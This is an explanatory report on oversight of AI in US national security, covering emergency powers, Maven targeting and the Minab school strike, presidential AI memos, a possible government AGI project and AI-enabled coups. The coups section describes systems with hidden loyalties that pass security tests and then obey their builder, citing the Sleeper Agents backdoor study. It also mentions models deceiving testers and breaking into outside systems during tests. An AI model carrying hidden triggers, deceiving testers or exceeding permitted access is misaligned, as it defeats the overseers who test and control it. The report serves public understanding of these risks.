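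Countries whose constitutions gave more generous emergency powers tended to have more deaths in disasters. The coefficient on the scale of emergency powers was 0.807, with deaths measured as a logarithm. No country moves from one end of the scale to the other, so it is fairer to compare constitutions one standard deviation, or 0.183, apart. Multiplying the two numbers and converting back from the logarithm gives about 16 per cent more deaths, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 29 per cent. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power.

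If misuse of emergency powers explained the extra deaths, they should appear mainly when governments had declared an emergency, but the result was much the same whether they had or not. Constitutions rarely change, so the finding rests mostly on differences between countries, and countries that give their leaders sweeping emergency powers may have worse governments in other ways. According to the paper's summary, human rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare, but neither of the paper's two human rights indices shows a statistically clear effect of this kind. The study gives good reason to doubt that extra powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

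Whether an emergency harms democracy seems to depend on its type. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events but not with natural disasters. Leaders may abuse political emergencies more, or political turmoil may itself damage democracy. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate, which supports Ackerman and Dyzenhaus. However, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that constitutions that make emergencies easy to declare lead to more declarations after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. Rules about declaring an emergency may therefore restrain governments less during political turmoil, when the temptation to abuse emergency powers is greatest, as Posner and Vermeule would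 expect.

*War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) deals with selection more directly, comparing countries that entered 135 conflicts since 1948 with countries that stayed at peace. In the countries that went to war, an index of democracy fell by about 3 per cent when the conflict began and was 13 per cent lower than in the peaceful countries ten years later, although half of the conflicts lasted three years or less. Before the conflicts, these countries had been no less democratic than the others and their institutions had been improving slightly, so an existing decline does not explain the result.

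The decline in democracy appeared only in some settings, including civil wars, first conflicts and wars that the government won. It did not appear in wars between states, so the finding has little relevance to the United States and Iran. It is more relevant to the old claim that a country in danger needs a freer executive, because Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that weakening democracy made victory more likely.

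The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* (2026) traces democratic decline under states of emergency in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The comparison shows how a government can prolong emergencies and use emergency powers for other purposes. Because democracy had declined in all five countries, it cannot show how often emergencies do harm. Hungary has had one emergency after another since 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and its government used the powers for purposes unrelated to the declared crisis.

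### A danger that does not end

Ackerman and Gross assumed that emergencies end. An emergency created by a dangerous technology may not end, because people do not forget how to build the technology. This was true of the atomic bomb and may be true of advanced AI.

Ackerman's scheme would end emergency powers over such a technology after about seven months unless four fifths of legislators kept renewing them. A government that expected to need the powers for decades would instead ask for a permanent statute, as happened with atomic energy in 1946. Ackerman's thresholds would then never apply, unless Congress wrote expiry dates into the ordinary law. Gross's model, in which an official breaks the law once and confesses, fits even less well, because an official cannot run a laboratory illegally for twenty years. Once the public has ratified the programme, it becomes part of normal law, which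 Gross wanted to avoid.

Posner and Vermeule would expect Congress to delegate broadly after the first serious accident, and presidents to keep the powers for as long as voters trusted them. If the danger lasted, voters would have several elections in which to withdraw that trust, but they would have to judge a programme whose successes and failures might both be secret. Glennon would expect the same experts to run the programme under every president. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* gives this worry some support, tentatively concluding that terrorism harms democracy more by building up the security apparatus and souring politics than through emergency powers.

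The checks that Goldsmith and Sagar describe work better over time, because reporters, lawyers and uneasy insiders have longer to find things out. But they are slow: the Bush administration began collecting telephone records in October 2001, and Congress did not end the practice until June 2015. A delay of nearly fourteen years may be tolerable for a programme that Congress can shut down, but not for an irreversible decision.

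Dyzenhaus's position is strongest when the danger is permanent, because the argument from speed is then much weaker. A missile warning leaves no time to consult a court, but a government that expects a threat to last for decades can set up a review body with security-cleared experts long before it needs one. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was such a body. It got locks put on nuclear weapons in Europe, but it also came to share the ambitions of the agency it oversaw.

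## 2017 onward: AI inside military and intelligence agencies

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In 2026 its successor, the Maven Smart System, supported almost all American strikes on Iran. Agencies use such software mostly in secret, and often neither its users nor its makers can explain why it gave a particular answer. On the first day of the war an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, and members of Congress and reporters have tried ever since to find out what part AI played.

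### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2025) argued that AI makes secret decisions harder to check, even for people who are allowed to see them. She pictured one box inside another. The outer box is classification, which hides security decisions from enemies and therefore from the public too. Classification also limits what officials can see of each other's work. Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, said in a podcast interview that a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets, for example, will not have clearance for a counterterrorism operation elsewhere (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025).

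The inner box is the AI model. Most modern AI consists of neural networks, which turn data into an answer using a very large number of values set during training. No single value stands for "missile launcher", so an engineer cannot find the reason for an answer by inspecting the values. Researchers are working on ways to explain these systems, but Deeks doubted that they would succeed soon, because she understood that making a system more explainable tends to make it less capable. A system can also give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its answer.

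A senator who got past classification could once expect to find an official who knew why the agency had acted, but when the agency has relied on an AI model, the official may not know. In Bovens's terms, classification withholds information from the forum, here the senator, and the model can leave the actor, here the official, unable to justify the action.

At a September 2025 panel on the book, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University asked whether AI that is generally accurate differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. An analyst's hunch about an informer is also hard to inspect. But an analyst can form only a limited number of hunches in a day, while the head of the agency that ran Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour.

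### One target and its overseers

Suppose a system scans satellite images and lists a walled building as a weapons store. An analyst agrees, a military lawyer confirms that a weapons store is a lawful target, and a commander orders the strike. The building turns out to be a clinic. Each overseer would need something different to find out what went wrong:

| Overseer | What it would need to see | Likely obstacle |
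|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyer | The age of the images, the training data, and how often the model mistakes clinics for stores | A contractor may have trained the model and kept the data |
| Inspector general | What the screen showed the analyst, and for how long | The agency may have kept no record, and the president can dismiss the inspector |
| Congress | That AI was involved at all, then its error rate over many strikes | Reports on a strike need not mention AI |
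| Court | Evidence of why the system chose this building | The state secrets privilege, and officials who do not know |
| Ally | How the agency tests the system and which legal rules it applies | Sharing is voluntary |
| Press | The victims, the wreckage and an insider willing to talk | Classification |

According to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Deeks pointed out that members of Congress may not know which incidents involved AI, and so which ones to investigate. Deeks also wanted lawyers to advise before an agency builds or buys a system, but she suspected that they usually come in afterwards to fix problems.

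She expected little from the courts, though judges might push agencies towards explainable systems by refusing to accept "I don't know", and the surveillance court could ask how AI contributed to a claim of probable cause. Allies may be a stronger check, because they sometimes have access to American secrets and can withhold cooperation if they think a system breaks the law.

Some checks do not require anyone to look inside the model. Congress could demand a system's accuracy rate and cut off the money until it improved, as Deeks suggested, even if nobody could explain any of the system's answers. A system that was right 97 per cent of the time would still make 30 mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets. This rate can be measured only if someone checks after each strike what the missile hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran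 war was betrayed by AI*, that he thought the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever had made the decision.

### Deeks's remedies and her critics

Deeks's main proposal is a statute modelled on the covert action law. It would require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI personally, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and to notify Congress. It would ban AI in nuclear command and control and create a Joint Committee on AI, a form of oversight Congress last used for atomic energy. Deeks also wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI and how it tests the technology, and she proposes an expert board like the privacy board that examined the telephone records programme in 2014.

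Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center thought such reporting would improve on the status quo but doubted that it could be modeled on reports of covert actions and troop deployments. Those are distinct events that a president can report, while software that sorts battlefield data may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its many outputs deserve a notice. She also asked whether members and their staff could evaluate the material.

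Approving systems instead of individual uses would avoid part of this difficulty. The surveillance court already works this way for Section 702 collection, and Patel suggested that it could examine AI in its yearly reviews. A joint committee could do the same for targeting software. It would need expert staff and, unlike the atomic energy committee, some independence from the agencies it oversaw.

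Patel was also sceptical of voluntary openness, which could produce boilerplate. She preferred to have Congress require agencies to review their lists of AI systems for release and to set minimum staffing for the offices that check them. She doubted that technology companies would act as a restraint, since they were pressing for more military AI and might conceal flaws in their products.

At the Virginia panel, Lederman objected that Deeks relied on people who could no longer do their jobs. He said intelligence officials under Trump had to give the president the intelligence he wanted "or be fired", which left lawyers unable to act as a check. Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 supports this objection. Deeks told the panel she had grown more pessimistic about technology companies while writing the book. Her case for Congress also has a weakness, because both parties want to stay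 ahead of China in AI and may not want to slow its development.

The panellists also disagreed about how good AI would become. Danielle Citron doubted it would be more accurate than people, partly because developers train it on AI-generated "slop". Asaf Lubin expected systems that outperform people at most tasks, which would overturn current assumptions about governing them. Deeks had assumed such systems were not imminent, but thought they would make the double black box worse.

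### Rules that presidents wrote

Deeks observed that only the executive branch had imposed real rules on its own use of AI for national security. The most detailed were President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 and its companion framework. The framework banned some uses outright. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or profile people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
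- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained people oversaw it
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

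A second category, "high-impact" uses, covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for rights or safety, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Agencies could use such AI if they assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its users and had it independently evaluated.

An agency's chief AI officer, who was also responsible for promoting AI inside the agency, could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. Patel noted that agencies had to list their high-impact systems every year but did not have to publish the lists. Oversight officials also had to write annual reports, with public versions "to the greatest extent practicable".

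Biden adopted all this without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump could undo it in the same way. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which he told agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked certain Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The 2024 framework is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what agencies may do. Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

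According to Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, the June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed and from altering them without approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off their software during a battle. The Pentagon had already demanded contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of a model, which led to its dispute with Anthropic. Together, these rules leave companies little power to restrain how the military uses their products.

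Congress has legislated much less, but a president cannot revoke its statutes. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive on autonomous weapons. It must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A 2017 law requires an annual report on civilians killed in American operations. In late 2024 Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to disclose that software recommended the target in a particular strike.

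### Maven in the war with Iran

Google was an early contractor for Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, explained that users can pick a target and then a way to attack it by clicking on a screen (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was added to the system in late 2024. Commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, rank them by importance and generate a new list after an attack, all within minutes.

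American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He may be right about the speed, but the war was still going on in December, even though, according to O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

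Officers supposedly review every target before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that they have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. People also tend to accept a machine's conclusion even when they are supposed to check it, which researchers call automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after the ship's combat system labelled it a fighter. Crootof notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the crew had data contradicting that label, including the aircraft's size.

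### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while earlier reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave a toll of at least 175. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall built sometime from 2013 to 2016 separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

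Reporters established within weeks why the school was on a target list. Just Security reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and written a note, but investigators later found that the note was in a tool not connected to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Sources told CNN that senior officers had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that American forces were probably responsible.

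Finding out what AI had done proved much harder. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

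Later reports suggested otherwise. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review in September blamed reliance on Maven, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who worked to prevent civilian harm. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. That month, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

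Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he was being candid, even the company that built the model could not find out how the military had used it.

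These accounts may be compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into a decision faster and left less opportunity to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. Crootof blames the Pentagon's procedures more than its software. The Biden administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, partly because research in Afghanistan had traced half of such incidents to misidentified targets. Hegseth eliminated those positions. The school was probably on the list because of old data, but nobody outside the government can tell whether an officer looked closely at Maven's recommendation before approving it.

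The Pentagon had released no findings as of 26 November. Members of Congress say that the officer leading the inquiry submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the report again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

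The government has been more forthcoming when disclosure helped it. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June, while defending Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit, the government told a federal court that it had used Grok, his company's AI model, for strikes on Iran. That makes it hard to argue that merely confirming the use of AI in a war would endanger security. Disclosing how Maven ranks targets could endanger it, because Iran could use those details to hide its launchers.

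Earlier strikes suggest that outsiders may wait years for an answer about AI's role. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said AI had helped identify targets in the same wave of more than 85 strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about his case, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether his strike was among those the officer had described.

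During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. American helicopters attacked it, killing two men who, according to a survivor, were farm workers on their way home. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026) adds in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

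An outsider could therefore establish, mostly from satellite images and leaks, who destroyed the school and why the target list was wrong. On AI's role, the public has only anonymous sources who contradict one another. Hudson points out that in March, while the inquiry was still open, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme, which secures its funding.

### Promises of human control

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel objected that the directive does not explain what is appropriate or who decides. It covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to an officer largely falls outside it. An officer who approved a strike after twenty seconds could still count as a human in control. An Israeli intelligence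 source quoted by Airwars described spending about that long on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI tool used in Gaza, and called himself "a stamp of approval".

Governments have gone furthest in promising human control when it comes to nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. The American promise is broader because it also covers the information a president receives. Under sole launch authority, the president alone decides, and might have only minutes to notice that software had misread a radar signal.

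Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither country's legislature therefore has a text against which to judge its government.

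Even a written agreement would be hard to verify. Deeks pointed out that nuclear weapons are difficult to make and easy to count, while AI has civilian uses and inspectors cannot count it. She expected the rules for military AI to resemble those for cyberattacks, where countries have agreed on little beyond vague principles. An inspector can watch a crew dismantle a missile, but would have to see a country's targeting records to know whether an officer had really considered a strike.

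### Would machine logs help?

Such records could make AI easier to oversee than people. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Deeks, argued that humans are black boxes too, since officials often give false reasons for their decisions and may believe them. Deeks replied that Congress can question an official repeatedly until it gets closer to the truth. But software can record, without relying on anyone's memory, what data it received, what it recommended and when a human approved it.

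The history of surveillance supports Rozenshtein. In 2009 the National Security Agency could count exactly how many telephone numbers it had checked improperly, because the list was on a computer. For the same reason, Congress can follow the FBI's searches of Section 702 data from year to year. Nobody has a comparable count of how often officers misread a paper file. At Minab, investigators could discover the analyst's 2019 warning because it survived in a digital tool, whereas a remark to a colleague would have left no record.

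A log helps only if it records the right things. Analysts could use the "filtering tools" that troubled the surveillance court in March 2026 without triggering the rules on searches. The al-Rawi case suggests that the military either did not link its use of AI to individual strikes or would not admit that it could. It has the technical ability to do so. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. A strike record could include the same notice, along with the date of the newest image of the target and the time the reviewing officer spent on it. At Minab, those two facts would do much to show whether human control was meaningful.

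Logs also leave part of the inner box closed, because they record what a model recommended but not why. They also don't reveal every choice its designers made. Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted. The laws of war leave far more to interpretation than a speed limit does.

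Targeting logs would usually be classified, and the agency under investigation would hold them. The CIA destroyed its interrogation videotapes long before the Senate committee began its inquiry. A law on targeting logs would therefore have to bar agencies from deleting them and give inspectors and congressional committees the right to read them without the agency's consent.

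## 2024 onward: proposals for a state AI project, and AI in place of officials

Companies sold the Pentagon the AI in the Maven system, and officers decided whether to act on its results. Since 2024, American writers and officials have debated two larger changes. The government might take charge of developing the most advanced AI, as it did with the atomic bomb. AI might also replace many of the soldiers, analysts and lawyers who carry out a president's orders and have sometimes refused to.

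### A forecast and a recommendation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon, as Boeing does.

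Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese spies would steal superintelligence from any private company, because only the government could provide the vetting and physical protection needed to stop them. He also argued that competition would push companies to neglect safety. He regarded superintelligence as a weapon that an elected government should command, because a company's chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the state. He trusted long-established checks, such as generals refusing illegal orders, to restrain the government itself.

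He said that Congress and "even the Vice President" had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. This history is roughly right, although a few members of Congress and one vice president, Henry Wallace, did know. Confirmation would let senators question the officials once, before they started work.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission had called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission also said little about who would supervise the programme. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025)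 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

### What the Genesis Mission created

President Donald Trump invoked the same precedent on 24 November 2025, when he ordered a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, is more modest than the comparison suggests. The order required the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into one platform for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them.

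The order did not take over any company, create a new category of secret or set up a programme to build AGI. It provided no money and made the work subject to congressional appropriations. The existence and purpose of the Genesis Mission were therefore public from the start, unlike those of the bomb project. But the annual report the order requires from the energy secretary goes only to the president, so Congress has to ask for the same information or write a reporting duty into law.

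By December 2026 private companies still owned the leading American models, and Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed. Some observers thought the government's attitude was already changing. In September, Richards and Arrington (2026) wrote in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that advanced AI had gone from commercial software to something viewed as a strategic national asset.

### One project or several

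A single project would have some advantages. If a test suggested that a new model was dangerous, the project's managers could pause for three months without an American competitor overtaking them. Guards would have fewer sites to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, these companies' secrecy mainly keeps information from the American public. But spies can penetrate government projects too, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos for the Soviet Union.

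A more serious objection concerns how other countries would react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project, by hacking it to spoil a training run or even by attacking a data centre. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

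Their theory depends on rivals being able to tell how close a project is to success and on sabotage being able to stop it, and neither is certain. If they are right, though, secrecy would make a government project more dangerous, because a rival that could not see inside might assume the worst. Their strategy also relies on the security exception, because an American operation to sabotage a Chinese training run would probably be a covert action, and the president could limit disclosure to the Gang of Eight.

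Other critics doubt that a government project is coming. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments usually buy these rather than nationalise the industries. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by persuading officials to treat AI as a matter of national survival. The commission's report, published five months after his essays, makes this plausible, but officials also had other reasons to worry about China.

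How a project is funded may matter more to Congress than whether the government owns it. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel got into Oak Ridge because he could threaten the bomb's funding. A project that cost trillions of public dollars would be too big to hide in the Army's budget, so Congress would at least have to vote on it. But Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If the government only guarded these companies and received early access to their models, it might need very little money from Congress, and a member in Engel's position would have little funding to threaten. The Freedom of Information Act also does not generally cover a private company's own records.

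*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes seven features meant to reduce the risks if the government takes control of AGI development. Congress could require such features as a condition of funding, but only if it wrote them into law before the project began. Congressional leaders heard about the atomic bomb in 1944, when the plants were already under construction.

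### Making AI research secret

Another proposal would copy the law on atomic secrets. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme in which agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, even if it was done entirely outside government. Anyone who published it could face the same penalties as for leaking other classified information. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

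Keeping a single result secret can make a difference. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed among themselves to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of.

An AI classification law would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects academic research as speech. Courts let the government forbid publication in advance only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The one judge who applied atomic secrecy to a magazine, in the *Progressive* case of 1979, already knew how destructive a hydrogen bomb was. Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Stronger evidence of danger came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic disclosed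 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Those break-ins still fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation, and to block a research paper, a court would have to find that publishing that particular paper would cause such damage.

Existing law may cover some AI models. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has only combined public sources. A company can filter the answers of a model it runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the weights might be secret from the moment they encode the information. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that secrecy is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct such secrets,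 and suggest that governments focus on later steps towards a weapon.

Nuclear weapons were easier to keep secret than AI because, after 1946, the U.S. government owned the fissile material and nearly all the plants, so most people who knew the secrets worked for it or its contractors. AI companies own their models, employ researchers from many countries and could demand compensation if the government took their property. They also sell access to their models, and a customer, or a foreign competitor posing as one, can use the answers to train another model. Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and Chinese developers, whom an American secrecy law would not bind, release the weights of capable models for anyone to download.

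The case for protecting a model's weights is stronger than the case for classifying ideas, because weights are files that a company can secure, while an idea may be rediscovered by another researcher. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They also think a licensing system for new models would be easier to defend in court than classifying research, if the system has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and requires the government to justify each refusal.

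A broad classification law could also hide what the public most needs to know. The discovery that a model deceives its testers might count as sensitive research, and officials would be tempted to classify it if it embarrassed a government project. The Atomic Energy Commission hid its radiation experiments partly because it feared lawsuits. Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would instead restrict or ban research that advances frontier AI. This would limit science far more than classification would, but voters could read the rule and argue about it.

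### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person or a very small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy, if AI could do the jobs of the people they would otherwise need. Nobody has ever seized a country alone. A president who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers to guard the buildings, officials to run the ministries and technicians to keep the communications working. Each of them can refuse, and a plotter who expects refusals may never try.

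They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve their buyers but obey the builder. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government keep the best systems to themselves and use their superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power.

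Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model could learn to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Planting a flaw in code is much easier than planning a coup, but a tester who did not know the trigger could fail to detect either one.

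A coup through open loyalty is still some way off, because armies cannot yet do without people. But a government could gradually reduce the number of people it needs, for good reasons such as keeping soldiers out of danger, and so make a coup easier without anyone intending one.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to prohibit such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside groups. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these safeguards would be harder to maintain if the government merged the companies into one project. The military would then have only one supplier, and outsiders would probably need the government's permission to test that supplier's systems.

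### A president's model in every office

In a lecture published as *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI will let presidents do more without breaking the law, in four ways. Attacks that use AI will give them reasons to declare emergencies, which may not end because the attacks may never stop. Automated surveillance will let them enforce every law against everyone, although Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor offences. They will be able to flood public debate with AI-written messages, because the First Amendment does not limit what the government itself says. Secret military systems will act before anyone can review them.

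His fifth argument concerns control. Under the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone in the executive branch. In practice no president can supervise nearly three million employees, and most decisions never reach the White House. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this in a few steps:

1. The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts.
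2. Agencies install it, and officials have to consult it before they decide anything, such as a wetlands permit or an asylum claim.
3. The model predicts what the president would want, including on subjects the president has never considered.
4. White House staff show the president a sample of its decisions and use the answers to correct it.

Jack Goldsmith questioned this in a conversation with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He cited an American attack on a boat from Venezuela in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith doubted that a model could have predicted Trump's wishes better than the officers did. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences were unstable and that a model would add least in such prominent cases. He thought it would matter more in routine decisions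 that no political appointee has time to check, and that it would only need to match the president's wishes more closely than the officials it replaced.

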